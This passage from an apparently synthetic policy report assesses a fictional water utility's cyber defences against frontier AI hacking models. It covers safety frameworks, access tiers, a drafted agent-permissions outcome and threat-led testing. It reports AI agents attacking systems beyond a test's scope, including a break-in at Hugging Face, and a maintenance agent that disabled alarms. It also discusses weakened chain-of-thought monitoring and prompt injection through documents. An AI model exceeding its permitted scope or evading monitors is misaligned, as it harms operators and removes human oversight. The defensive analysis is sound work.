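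The template is still useful for weaker models, and for showing a reader which part of a developer's reasoning a new result affects.

### What has to carry the argument instead

Goemans and colleagues named two alternatives for a model that could do harm. A control argument is that safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model reliably refrains from it.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses refusals, automatic checks and restricted access to control malicious users. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to show that the model would stay within its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even 50 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of almost 6%, by the formula that applies to a model that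 fails every attempt at a test.

A control argument is also more fragile than an inability argument. If a model can't write an exploit, a stolen copy can't either, at least until someone improves it. But a stolen or downloaded copy of a capable model is no longer subject to the developer's safeguards, so a control argument also depends on the developer's security against theft.

OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well an overseer can monitor Astra this way. The monitors also check actions, so OpenAI can still catch a model whose reasoning reveals nothing, but it may have less warning.

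For Marlbeck, the argument also expires once a downloadable model matches Astra, even if it is still correct about OpenAI's own product.

### Tiered access

Developers now give some users more access to a model's hacking ability than others. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ordinary users could have it review code for security problems but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gives approved defenders more access through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes two tiers and recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work.

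In November OpenAI added a specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, which finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* that only authorised security researchers can use it. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that Anthropic and Google also offer their most cyber-capable configurations only through separate access tiers.

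Vetting users for access to an AI model resembles licensing people to buy explosives. Applicants show who they are and what they want the material for, and the licensing body decides how much to trust them. An AI developer, however, both sells access and decides who gets it, so it has a commercial interest in the decision. Approving too few people leaves defenders without help, but approving too many gives attackers more chances.

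Tiered access gives some defenders a bigger head start than others. Marlbeck has a small security team and no source code for its gateway, so it might gain little from Daybreak Blue even if OpenAI approved it for access. The gateway's manufacturer could gain much more by searching its own code. Marlbeck's assessors should therefore ask the manufacturer whether it has access, whether it has used that access to examine the gateway, and how quickly it fixes the flaws it finds.

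Approval is also a judgement about an organisation at one moment. Staff leave, and attackers break into security companies too, so approved accounts are worth protecting. Safeguards can also hinder defenders, and OpenAI acknowledges that it expected Astra's to cause them more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

An assessor should check which access tier a published score applies to. OpenAI ran Astra's exploit-writing benchmarks with Daybreak Blue access, so the scores overstate what a criminal could do with an ordinary account. They are a fair guide to what someone could do with a stolen account in that higher tier.

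### Thresholds as probabilities

A developer's threshold is a yes-or-no test, and a model that falls just short of it may be nearly as dangerous as one that meets it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised developers for using such cut-offs and for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "material". They noted that an early version of OpenAI's framework suggested a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

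They propose estimating probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, with a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows one node influencing another. A node influenced by others has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' states. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest.

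Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. A much smaller network for Marlbeck could have three nodes in a row:

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| *Q*: the phishing message is as good as an expert's | 30% |
| *C*: the engineer clicks the link | 54% if the message is that good, 12% if it is ordinary |
| *L*: the attacker gets a working login | 5% after a click, otherwise 0%, because staff also need a physical key |

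The click rates come from an experiment cited by Jackson and colleagues. Messages from a fully automated system and from human experts both had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for traditional messages. The other figures are invented. The chance of a click is 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12, or 24.6%. Multiplying by 5% gives a 1.2% chance that one message produces a login.

Suppose the regulator considers anything above 2% intolerable. A new model then makes good messages easy to produce, and *Q* rises from 30% to 80%. The chance of a click becomes 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 45.6%, and the chance of a login becomes 2.3%. The risk is now above the threshold, although Marlbeck's defences have not changed. The network also shows how the risk could be brought back below 2%. If better handling of the physical keys cuts logins from 5% of clicks to 4%, the chance of a login falls to 1.8%.

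Investigators can also use a click to estimate how likely it is that the message was expert-quality. If an engineer clicks while *Q* is still 30%, that chance is 0.162 / 0.246, or 66%. The estimate could help them decide whether to look for a capable attacker.

The network's inputs may be unreliable, even though its arithmetic is sound. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled incidents is scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Somebody also has to keep the network up to date. The regulator can't use it to determine whether 2% is the right limit, because that is a decision for society. For now, a network like this is probably more useful for exposing assumptions than for predicting attacks. Two assessors who disagree about Marlbeck could find that they differ only on the 5% figure, and then test that figure.

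### Grading the developers' promises

Thresholds, safeguards and access tiers all depend on developers keeping their promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) examined 12 developers' written commitments. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

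| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining every developer's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The last column shows that a developer could score three times the median by copying what its competitors already promise, which suggests that impossible standards aren't the only reason for the low scores.

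Marlbeck relies on some of the areas where developers' commitments are weakest. Seven of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule of tests. But Microsoft promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months to catch improvements from better tools and further training, and Anthropic specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power as triggers for retesting. Without such a promise, a hosted model could become more capable between releases without anyone retesting it. No developer promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

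Stelling and colleagues also found promises that depend on competitors. Google DeepMind, for example, allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. This is reasonable for a single company, because holding back a model does little good if an equivalent is already on sale. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk that Marlbeck has to withstand can keep rising while each release adds only a little.

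Some developers have since revised their frameworks, but not all of the revisions made them stricter. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it published a long explanation. The 34% figure for Anthropic refers to the earlier version of its framework.

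Stelling and colleagues describe the limits of their grading. They checked whether companies' documents describe a process, not whether the companies follow it or whether it works. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. OpenAI scored 33% and still delayed Astra as a precaution, but a regulator can't rely on precautions that a developer is free to skip next time.

The law is starting to make these documents matter more. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines could encourage developers to commit to less, because a framework that says only what a developer "may" do is hard to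 violate.

### From a threshold to a threat assumption

Marlbeck's regulator has no use for the word "Critical" until someone turns it into a changed line in the threat assumption. In September the assessor could have worked through GPT-6 Astra's rating like this:

| Question | Evidence | Change for Marlbeck |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | It finds unknown flaws in hardened systems and combines them | "One unpublished flaw in the gateway" becomes "one in the gateway and one in a system behind it" |
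| Who can use that ability? | Approved users, and anyone who steals the model or gets round its safeguards | The new line is provisional, and becomes firm when a downloadable model catches up |
| What does an attack cost? | The rating includes no price | The cost line stays the same until somebody publishes a test with costs |
| Which verdicts relied on the old line? | Marlbeck's own assessment | The assessor revisits secure design and vulnerability management, but not staff training |

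OpenAI tested browsers and operating systems, so the assessor has to judge whether a remote-access gateway is easier or harder to break than those. Easier seems the safer guess, because fewer people look for flaws in gateways.

Waiting for the Critical rating would also have been a mistake. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, a month before Marlbeck's assessors assumed that a criminal gang could not find new flaws. The lower High threshold is more important to watch for a company with ordinary defences.

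OpenAI's scale won't register further progress either, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed, because it has no level above Critical. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, on 17 November, two weeks before AISI's results. To find changes that the rating can't show, an assessor would have to read the card's sections on cyber capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

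A standard way of making this translation would have to show how to infer risk from a model's test performance, which the Frontier Model Forum still listed as an open problem in February 2026. An operator would then need to know what that risk means for its own network. Developers set their thresholds to decide whether a release could cause severe harm anywhere in the world, and they know nothing about Marlbeck's gateway. The water regulator is better placed to make the translation, and could publish a page each time a model crosses a threshold, giving the new line, the date it takes effect and the ratings to revisit.

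## Additions for operators: AI-specific outcomes and attack testing

When a line in the threat assumption changes, Marlbeck's assessors can tell which ratings to revisit. That doesn't help much if the indicators behind those ratings don't cover what changed, such as what a software agent is allowed to do. The operator or its regulator then has to add to the framework. They can also test the defences directly by having someone attack them.

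### Three ways to extend the CAF

NCSC lets a regulator adapt the CAF to its sector in three ways:

1. It can set a sector profile, with its own target ratings.
2. It can publish an interpretation, which explains what an existing outcome or indicator means in that sector.
3. It can define an additional outcome or indicator, if an interpretation can't adequately cover the requirement.

Regulators already use all of these. The Drinking Water Inspectorate expects operators in England to assess themselves every year against a Sector Specific Profile and an enhanced one, according to its *Implementation Guidance for the Network and Information Systems NIS Regulations 2018* (2025). A real Marlbeck would also have to carry out a risk assessment for the computers that control its machinery, because the Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025* requires one from companies serving at least 200,000 people.

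Health bodies have gone further. NHS England's *Overview of the CAF-aligned DSPT* points to guidance on interpreting each outcome in health and care. The NHS's *Cyber Assessment Framework–aligned Data Security and Protection Toolkit* (2025) adds a fifth objective, on using and sharing information lawfully and appropriately. Objectives written mainly about attackers deal poorly with a hospital clerk who uses a valid login to look up a neighbour's records. The same is largely true of Marlbeck's maintenance agent, which had valid access and switched off the alarms.

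A new profile is the quickest option because the regulator doesn't have to write any indicators. Three existing indicators are especially relevant to AI agents. They cover restricting automated decisions (B4.a), understanding and replicating them (B4.b), and detecting undesirable system behaviour (C1.a). All three are in green columns, so a regulator that wants them has to require all 22 indicators in those columns. Most of the other 19 are worth having, but Marlbeck might spend its budget on better log analysis before it restricts any agents.

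An additional outcome is more precise, but the extension routes are meant for sectors, and AI isn't a sector. Twelve regulators could each define "agent" differently, and a company selling the same assistant to hospitals and water companies would have to satisfy at least two definitions. Regulators would do better to agree on one text, which NCSC could later move into the common core.

### What the AI security instruments require

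The regulators could build on the UK government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which was published in January 2025 and has 13 principles. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The Code is aimed mainly at developers and "system operators", the organisations that put an AI system into use. Marlbeck would be a system operator when it runs its assistant.

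Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through several examples, including organisations that build a chatbot on another company's model. In the guide, "regularly" can mean continuously, daily or weekly for high-risk uses, and quarterly or annually for lower-risk ones. This range gives an assessor more guidance than the CAF's "promptly", though someone still has to decide how risky a system is.

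The guide treats models as things to protect and as parts of a system. Its list of threats includes "excessive agency", in which an AI system can act beyond its intended scope. It does not cover criminals' misuse of AI, although Sotiropoulos notes that some of the same measures would help. He also left out any method for checking whether an organisation conforms, so Marlbeck needs evidence for a supplier's statement that it follows the Code, as it would for any other vendor claim.

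The US equivalent covers attackers as well. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) considers each outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. Even an organisation with no AI of its own can use the last of these. The profile is voluntary and helps organisations set priorities. The December 2025 text was a preliminary draft, with comments due by the end of January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft after that, so a regulator that borrows from the profile should record which version it used.

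NIST has also been developing control overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, adjusted for a particular use, so it specifies what to install more exactly than the profile does. A British operator couldn't simply adopt one, because the CAF's risk management outcome (A2.a) has a red indicator for companies that apply measures "from a control catalogue" without considering how they protect the essential function. Marlbeck could take ideas from an overlay, but would have to explain how each control helps protect the water supply.

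NCSC Ireland's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* sets out seven principles, drawn from the ETSI standard, that cover an AI system from design to end of life. They are for public bodies, though other organisations can use them. NCSC Ireland plans to map each principle to CyFun, a Belgian framework already used to assess Irish organisations, so that teams can reuse their evidence and avoid a second assessment. A spreadsheet would record the evidence, decisions, risks and owners for each project. In June 2026 the mapping and the spreadsheet, the most useful parts for an assessor, were still marked "coming soon".

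The table sorts the contents of these instruments by CAF objective. The judgements in the last three columns are suggestions, not official positions. CyFun groups its controls by the same functions as NIST.

| CAF objective | UK Code and ETSI standard | NIST and CyFun functions | CAF already covers | Needs an interpretation | Needs an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Threats and risks; assets; supply chain; records of data, models and prompts | Govern, identify | Attackers who use AI (A2.b); suppliers' duties (A4.a) | The inventory includes models, prompts and agents (A3.a); provenance includes where a model came from and who trained it further (A4.b) | – |
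| B. Protecting against attack | Secure design; human responsibility; infrastructure; testing; updates; disposal; staff awareness | Protect | Logins, network zones, backups | What it means to mitigate attacks hidden in content (B4.a) and to replicate a decision (B4.b) | Agent permissions |
| C. Detecting events | Monitoring of the system's behaviour | Detect | Protection of logs, threat hunting | "Normal" behaviour has to be relearned after a change of model (C1.f) | – |
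| D. Minimising impact | Communication with users and others affected | Respond, recover | Response plans | Exercises include losing a model that neighbouring companies also use (D1.c) | Quick withdrawal of a model |

The wording on hidden content shows why interpretations matter. For a green rating on secure design, a company must mitigate content-based attacks for all inputs that affect its essential function, for example by inspecting and cleaning them. No filter can reliably remove hidden instructions from a contractor's report, so any assistant that reads free text would fail under a strict reading, while a weak filter would be enough under a loose one. A regulator could specify that, for language models, "mitigated" means that a successful injection could not lead to an action that harms the service.

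The regulator could accept a log for replicating decisions if it records the input, the retrieved documents, the model version and the settings, and if the operator can use these to show how an action came about.

Model provenance is a borderline case for a separate outcome. The CAF already expects suppliers to understand the "composition and provenance" of their software, and a regulator can say that this includes model weights. A separate outcome would mostly add paperwork, because nobody can yet predict well how a model will behave, even with a perfect record of where it came from.

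The CAF does have a gap on withdrawing models. The outcome on response capability (D1.b) requires a company to have back-up mechanisms in case its main systems "fail or are unavailable", but a company may have to switch off a model with a newly discovered fault while it is still running normally. The same model may also be used in several products. One extra indicator would probably be enough: staff can identify every product that uses a given model and stop using that model within a stated time.

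### A drafted outcome on agent permissions

The CAF covers part of this subject too. Principle B2, on identity and access, mentions "automated functions" as well as people, and granting more access than necessary is a red indicator under B2.d. An assessor could use that indicator alone to fail an agent with far too much access.

Those indicators assume that a company can decide in advance how much access is necessary and then review it periodically. But the safe level of access for an agent can change from minute to minute, depending on whose text it is reading. An agent can also combine permitted actions in a harmful way, faster than anyone can review them. The following outcome is an illustration and isn't part of the CAF. Its code, B2.e, is the next unused one.

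**B2.e Agent permissions (illustration).** You limit each AI agent's permissions on the systems that support your essential function, and you can stop any agent quickly, whoever supplies it.

| Not achieved: at least one statement is true | Achieved: all statements are true |
|---|---|
| You have no complete list of the agents that can act on these systems, including suppliers' agents. | Each agent has its own identity, a named owner and a written list of permitted actions. |
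| An agent works through a person's account or shares an account. | Software outside the model enforces the list and blocks everything else. |
| Only an agent's instructions prevent it from taking a forbidden action. | While an agent processes someone's text, it has no more permissions than that person. |
| An agent can widen its own permissions, switch off its monitoring or edit its logs. | A person approves any action that could interrupt the essential function, after seeing the original evidence and not just the agent's summary. |
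| Nobody on duty has the authority and the means to disconnect an agent. | You attempt forbidden actions after every change of model, tools or permissions, and every attempt fails. |
| | Staff on duty can disconnect any agent within five minutes, and they practise working without it. |

An "agent" here is software in which an AI model chooses the next action. This excludes a controller that opens a valve when pressure drops, which engineers already know how to assess.

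Marlbeck's maintenance agent fails because it could switch off the alarms and its instructions were the only safeguard. The work-order assistant does better because it has its own account and an engineer approves its orders, but the company would have to change the approval screen if it shows only a summary. An assessor could check most of this in an afternoon by choosing three forbidden actions, watching someone attempt them through the agent's account, and asking the duty engineer to disconnect the agent.

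There is deliberately no amber column, so a regulator that includes this outcome in its profile has to require all of it.

The draft's five-minute limit is arbitrary, and a fixed number moves the CAF a little closer to the checklist that NCSC wanted to avoid. A fast agent could do serious damage in five seconds, so the limit is useful only alongside the blocked actions. A regulator should probably try the outcome on a few companies first to see whether different assessors reach the same rating.

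### How a threat-led penetration test works

Even with a good outcome, the assessor is judging only documents, settings and small trials. In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether they can get in. A threat-led test is more demanding because the testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target that organisation, usually on live systems and without most of the defenders knowing.

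Banks have the most developed schemes. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires such tests of important financial firms, usually at least every three years. The schemes divide their phases slightly differently, but a water company that borrowed the method would go through these steps:

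1. **Preparation.** Marlbeck and its regulator agree which services matter and what the testers should try to reach, such as the ability to stop a pump. A small control group manages the test and keeps it secret from the security team.
2. **Threat intelligence.** A specialist company studies who might attack Marlbeck and what they could learn about it from public sources. It turns this into a few realistic scenarios.
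3. **Attack.** A separate team of testers follows the scenarios for weeks. Under the EU rules, the active part lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the later defences also get a test.
4. **Closure.** The testers reveal what they did. They and the defenders compare records, replay important steps and agree what to repair. The regulator sees the plan.

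Attack testing produces a list of weaknesses and a plan for fixing them, with no pass or fail grade. It also shows whether anyone noticed the intruders, which is hard to learn from an interview or a network diagram.

The CAF doesn't require this kind of test, but it would provide evidence for several outcomes. A green rating on vulnerability management calls for third-party testing, and NCSC mentions red-teaming (imitating an attacker) as one way to test recovery plans. A design review doesn't fully replace testing, since experts reviewed Zero Energy before AI models found a way through it.

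Water companies such as Marlbeck have to be more careful than banks about live tests, because they can't take back contaminated water the way a bank can reverse a wrong payment. The testers should stop once they have shown that they could control a pump, and try the last step on a spare controller.

### When the testers use frontier models

The leading models change what a tester can do in a week. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026) reports that NCSC's director of operations said these models were "democratizing" penetration testing and red teaming within the UK government. A company that cannot afford 12 weeks of specialists might be able to pay for a shorter test in which a model does much of the work.

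The scenarios would also need to change. Threat intelligence mostly describes what known groups have done, which is a poor guide to what they could do with a model released last month. Marlbeck could instead give the testers its written threat assumption. They would use a model on general sale, start with one employee's password, and stop after £20,000 or 50 hours. If they reached the pumps within those limits, the defences would not meet the chosen standard. If they failed, that would be weaker evidence that the defences do meet it, because a second attempt might succeed.

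Cheaper tests can also be more frequent. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in the three years between tests. If it doubled every eight months, it would still grow about 23-fold. The financial schemes' three-year interval made sense when testing was expensive and attackers improved slowly. Marlbeck might keep a full test every three years and repeat the scenario that came closest to succeeding whenever a much stronger model comes out.

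AI testers can attack systems outside the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. Telling them to stay inside Marlbeck's network is therefore not enough. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises organisations that use AI to look for flaws to limit its access, give it an account with only the permissions it needs, and ideally keep it in a test or development environment. That advice conflicts with the main purpose of a threat-led test, which is to attack live systems while real defenders are at work.

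As a compromise, Marlbeck could let the model look for attack routes in a copy of the network, then have human testers try the best ones on the live system. The copy will never be exact, and Marlbeck would learn less about how its staff would cope with an attack at machine speed. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for equipment that can stop the water supply. On the office network, the company could run an agent live behind a firewall that blocks it from reaching anything else, with someone ready to disconnect it.

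A hosted model may send Marlbeck's network details to the developer, so the control group also has to settle in the contract what happens to them. Testers with vetted access may get help that a criminal's account would not get, so the final report should include which kind of access they had. Testers should also confirm each success from the machines' own logs.

### The UK government's pilots and Project Dromos

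The British government has tried a narrower kind of AI testing, in which models search code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly, in-person hackathons where staff from nine government organisations scanned code that departments had already published. The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools.

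One team passed each collection of code through six AI stages, each checking and challenging the previous stage's output. A person then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had models follow up the leads, combine separate flaws into possible attack routes, and check whether each was real. A third department wrote reusable instructions so it could repeat the audit across hundreds of services.

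Together they recorded 407 findings, including ways to bypass a login, expose data or run an attacker's code. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

One flaw was in the automated process behind an important digital service. Anyone could comment on a proposed change to the service's code. A comment with the right structure started the process, which inserted the commenter's text into a step that ran it as a command. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered the proposed change but not comments on it. An attacker could have stolen the passwords and keys that the process used, and perhaps altered trusted code. If Marlbeck's software supplier had the same flaw, Marlbeck might install a tampered update that arrived through the proper channels.

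Later announcements use larger numbers. In October, the Cabinet Office referred to more than a thousand vulnerabilities from the same two pilots as Narayan's figure of 1,352. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) identifies those pilots as Project Dromos, so the project's "more than 1,300" should not be added to the total. The 407 are probably part of that total too, because the Cabinet Office cites the hackathons when describing the pilots. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work.

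The total is hard to interpret because, as Chapman notes, the government has published no breakdown by severity or department. It says it has fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them, but the 1,352 could include ten critical flaws or 500. Some of the 407 were already known and harmless because of other protections, but nobody has said how many. The £13,000 covers tokens but not the staff who checked the results, whose time may have cost far more.

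The pilots also weren't compared with a month of ordinary scanning by the same people, so they don't show how many flaws only AI would have found. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says that models traced weaknesses from one service into another, which traditional scanners can't do. That ability may matter more than the number of flaws. A search of code also misses badly configured machines, stolen passwords and most of what a threat-led test would examine. The pilots are good evidence that searching code with AI is cheap and worth doing, but they don't show much about how secure the 18 departments now are.

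### Can repair teams keep up?

One objection to this testing is that companies already have more known flaws than they can fix. The hackathon teams' models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Poorly planned runs wasted tokens on unimportant targets, and weak review left stretched security teams with extra work. The centre concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, raises a similar doubt about two programmes meant to expose risks in British infrastructure, NERV and Cyber Shield, whose success depends on execution as well as technology.

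The CAF could unintentionally make this worse. It treats leaving risks unresolved on a register "for prolonged periods of time" while they wait for resources as a red indicator. A company that runs an AI search and records 400 flaws could therefore get a worse rating than one that never searched, and managers who understand this may decide not to run a search.

The usual response is to first fix the flaws that attackers can exploit. NCSC New Zealand advises ranking flaws in open-source software by how severe their impact would be, how accessible the affected system is, and how easy they are to exploit. The departments in the hackathons similarly patched the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable.

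Suppose a search gives Marlbeck 400 possible flaws, and each takes half an hour to check. One person would need five weeks to check them all. The network diagram shows that an attacker could reach only 100 of them from the starting points in the threat assumption, so the staff check those first, which takes 50 hours. They find that 70 are real and that 14 lie on a route to the pumps. At five repairs a week, Marlbeck can fix the 14 in about three weeks. If 70% of all 400 are real, fixing all the real ones would take 56 weeks.

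The reply works well in that example, but it depends on the ranking staying correct. A new model can make a difficult flaw easy to exploit, or combine several minor flaws into a serious attack that a ranking of single flaws would not show. Ranking whole attack routes is safer. If six routes to the pumps all pass through the shared administrator account on the old server, removing that account helps more than fixing six separate flaws, and it also protects against undiscovered routes through it. NCSC New Zealand similarly recommends changes that address root causes and whole classes of flaw.

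Marlbeck also can't repair software it doesn't own, however well it ranks the flaws. If the most dangerous flaw is in the gateway, the company can report it, disconnect the gateway and wait for a repair. A government department that wrote its own code can start on the repair the same day. A water company may therefore struggle to match the pilots' record of fixing all the critical flaws.

To avoid penalizing companies for looking for flaws, a regulator could assess how long each confirmed route from an assumed starting point to the pumps stayed open, and what Marlbeck did in the meantime, instead of counting the flaws on the list. By that measure, a company with 260 minor flaws still waiting to be fixed could do better than one with a single flaw that has left the control room exposed since March.

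## A worked assessment across three model releases

If a regulator judges Marlbeck by how long a dangerous route stays open, the result depends on how fast attackers work. Their speed changed a great deal between July and November 2026. The following illustration covers an assessment of the company in July and reassessments in September and December, with no changes at Marlbeck in between. Its staff, habits and ratings are invented, but the CAF indicators and the models' test results are real.

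The illustration departs from the actual dates only in using AISI's results before they were published. AISI published its results for all three models on 1 December, so a real assessor in September would have had OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra but no running time.

### The boundary and the attacker

The boundary includes the remote-access gateway, the office network, the control-room network and the pump controllers. The billing website and the model behind the work-order assistant are outside it. The supplier pins that model to one version, so that only the attackers' models change.

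The illustration also assumes that Marlbeck has removed the shared administrator account from its old server, and that its office network is as hard to take over as Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. That is generous to a water company. According to Zorz, taking over the simulated network meant recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account for the research department's Windows machines. At Marlbeck, it would mean control of the office computers, but not yet of the pumps.

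| Threat assumption (illustration) | July: GPT-5.6 Sol | September: GPT-6 Astra | December: GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over the office network from a foothold | No model on sale can do it alone | 42.6 hours (median) | 15.4 hours (median), 5.3 hours (fastest) |
| First attack through a newly announced gateway flaw | 48 hours after the announcement | 48 hours | 12 hours |
| Limit per attempt | £20,000 and 50 hours of a model's running time | Same | Same |

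The 48 hours consist of 12 to build the exploit and 36 to pick Marlbeck as a target and reach it. The assumption that the attacker can get round the developer's safeguards is the most pessimistic one until a downloadable model is as capable.

### July: Marlbeck meets its targets

Understanding threat (A2.b) and vulnerability management (B4.d) are single outcomes. Security monitoring (C1) is a principle with six outcomes, and response planning (D1) is a principle with three. The illustration follows two outcomes from each principle. The wording in quotation marks is the NCSC's.

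| Outcome | What Marlbeck does | Indicator that decides the rating | July rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2.b Understanding threat | In July it traced every step from the internet to the pumps, with a defence at each; the next update is due in a year | Green: "a detailed understanding of current threats" | Achieved |
| B4.d Vulnerability management | It fixes gateway flaws within 48 hours; internal flaws wait for a quarterly shutdown | Amber: "temporary mitigations for an extended period" | Partially achieved |
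| C1.b Securing logs | It keeps logs on a separate server, which the office network's administrators can log in to | Green: protection from "threats comparable to those that it is trying to identify" | Achieved |
| C1.c Generating alerts | An analyst reviews alerts at 9 every morning; the on-call engineer does it at weekends | Amber: "Logs are monitored at regular intervals" | Partially achieved |
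| D1.a Response plan | Its plan covers ransomware, phishing and the loss of a supplier | Amber: "known and well understood attacks only" | Partially achieved |
| D1.b Response capability | Crews can run the pumps by hand and practise twice a year | Green: back-up mechanisms that can be "readily activated" | Achieved |

The regulator's target is "achieved" for D1.b, which has no amber column, and "partially achieved" for the other five. Marlbeck meets all six targets.

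The 48-hour repair time is acceptable only because the assessor expects no attack in less than 48 hours. The assessor records this reason beside the B4.d rating.

### Will anyone see the alert in time?

The monitoring rating (C1.c) depends on whether Marlbeck can contain an attack before it succeeds. Suppose an attack triggers a visible alert when it starts and takes *T* hours to succeed. Marlbeck reviews its alerts every *R* hours and needs another *D* hours to contain the attack after someone sees the alert.

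If the attack starts at a random point in the review cycle, the alert waits somewhere between 0 and *R* hours, with every wait equally likely. Marlbeck contains the attack if the wait plus *D* is no more than *T*, which means the wait can be at most *T − D*. The proportion of waits that short is (*T − D*)/*R*, except that a probability can't go below 0 or above 1:

chance of containment = min(1, max(0, *T − D*) / *R*)

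Marlbeck's *R* is 24 hours. Its *D* is 8 hours: two to confirm that an alert is real, two for an engineer to reach the site, and four to isolate the affected machines without stopping the pumps.

| Attack | *T* | *T − D* | Chance of containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 34.6 hours | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 7.4 hours | 31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | −2.7 hours | 0% |

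There is no row for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never took over the network and so has no *T*.

In the middle row, the analyst has to see the alert within 7 hours and 24 minutes. With a daily review at 9 am, Marlbeck can stop only attacks that start between 1:36 am and 9 am. An attacker who knows the routine could start at 10 am and succeed every time. Timing doesn't help with the 42.6-hour attack, because the longest wait plus containment takes 32 hours. If *R + D* is no more than *T*, Marlbeck can stop the attack no matter when it starts.

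### September: two ratings fall, but no target is missed

GPT-6 Astra can take over the office network within the 50-hour limit, so the first line of the July threat assumption is false.

The rating for understanding threat drops to "partially achieved". Marlbeck's July analysis included the claim that no model on sale could complete the takeover alone, so the company no longer has a detailed understanding of current threats. It still understands the common ones, which is enough for amber.

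Securing logs (C1.b) also drops to "partially achieved". NCSC's green indicator depends on the threat, which now includes an intruder who takes over the office network's administrator accounts. Those accounts can log in to the log server, so the intruder could delete evidence of the intrusion.

Vulnerability management stays amber, although leaving internal flaws unfixed for three months until a shutdown is now riskier. The assessor can't lower the rating for that, because NCSC's amber column allows the delay. The regulator can address the risk by raising its target to green.

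Monitoring also stays amber. The median successful run leaves 10.6 hours to spare, but half of the successful runs left that much time or less. For a 30-hour run, the chance of catching the attack in time would fall to 22/24, or 92%. The chance also depends on the weekend reviews. If the on-call engineer skips them, the gap from Friday morning to Monday morning is 72 hours, and the chance of catching an attack that starts in that gap is 34.6/72, or 48%.

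Marlbeck still meets all six targets. A regulator that checks only whether companies meet their targets would see no difference between July and September.

### December: three targets missed

By December, the evidence includes real attacks as well as tests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that NCSC had seen this rise since September. Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents in which attackers used AI agent software originally built for security testing, together with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

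| Outcome (illustration) | July | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2.b Understanding threat | Achieved | Partially achieved | Not achieved |
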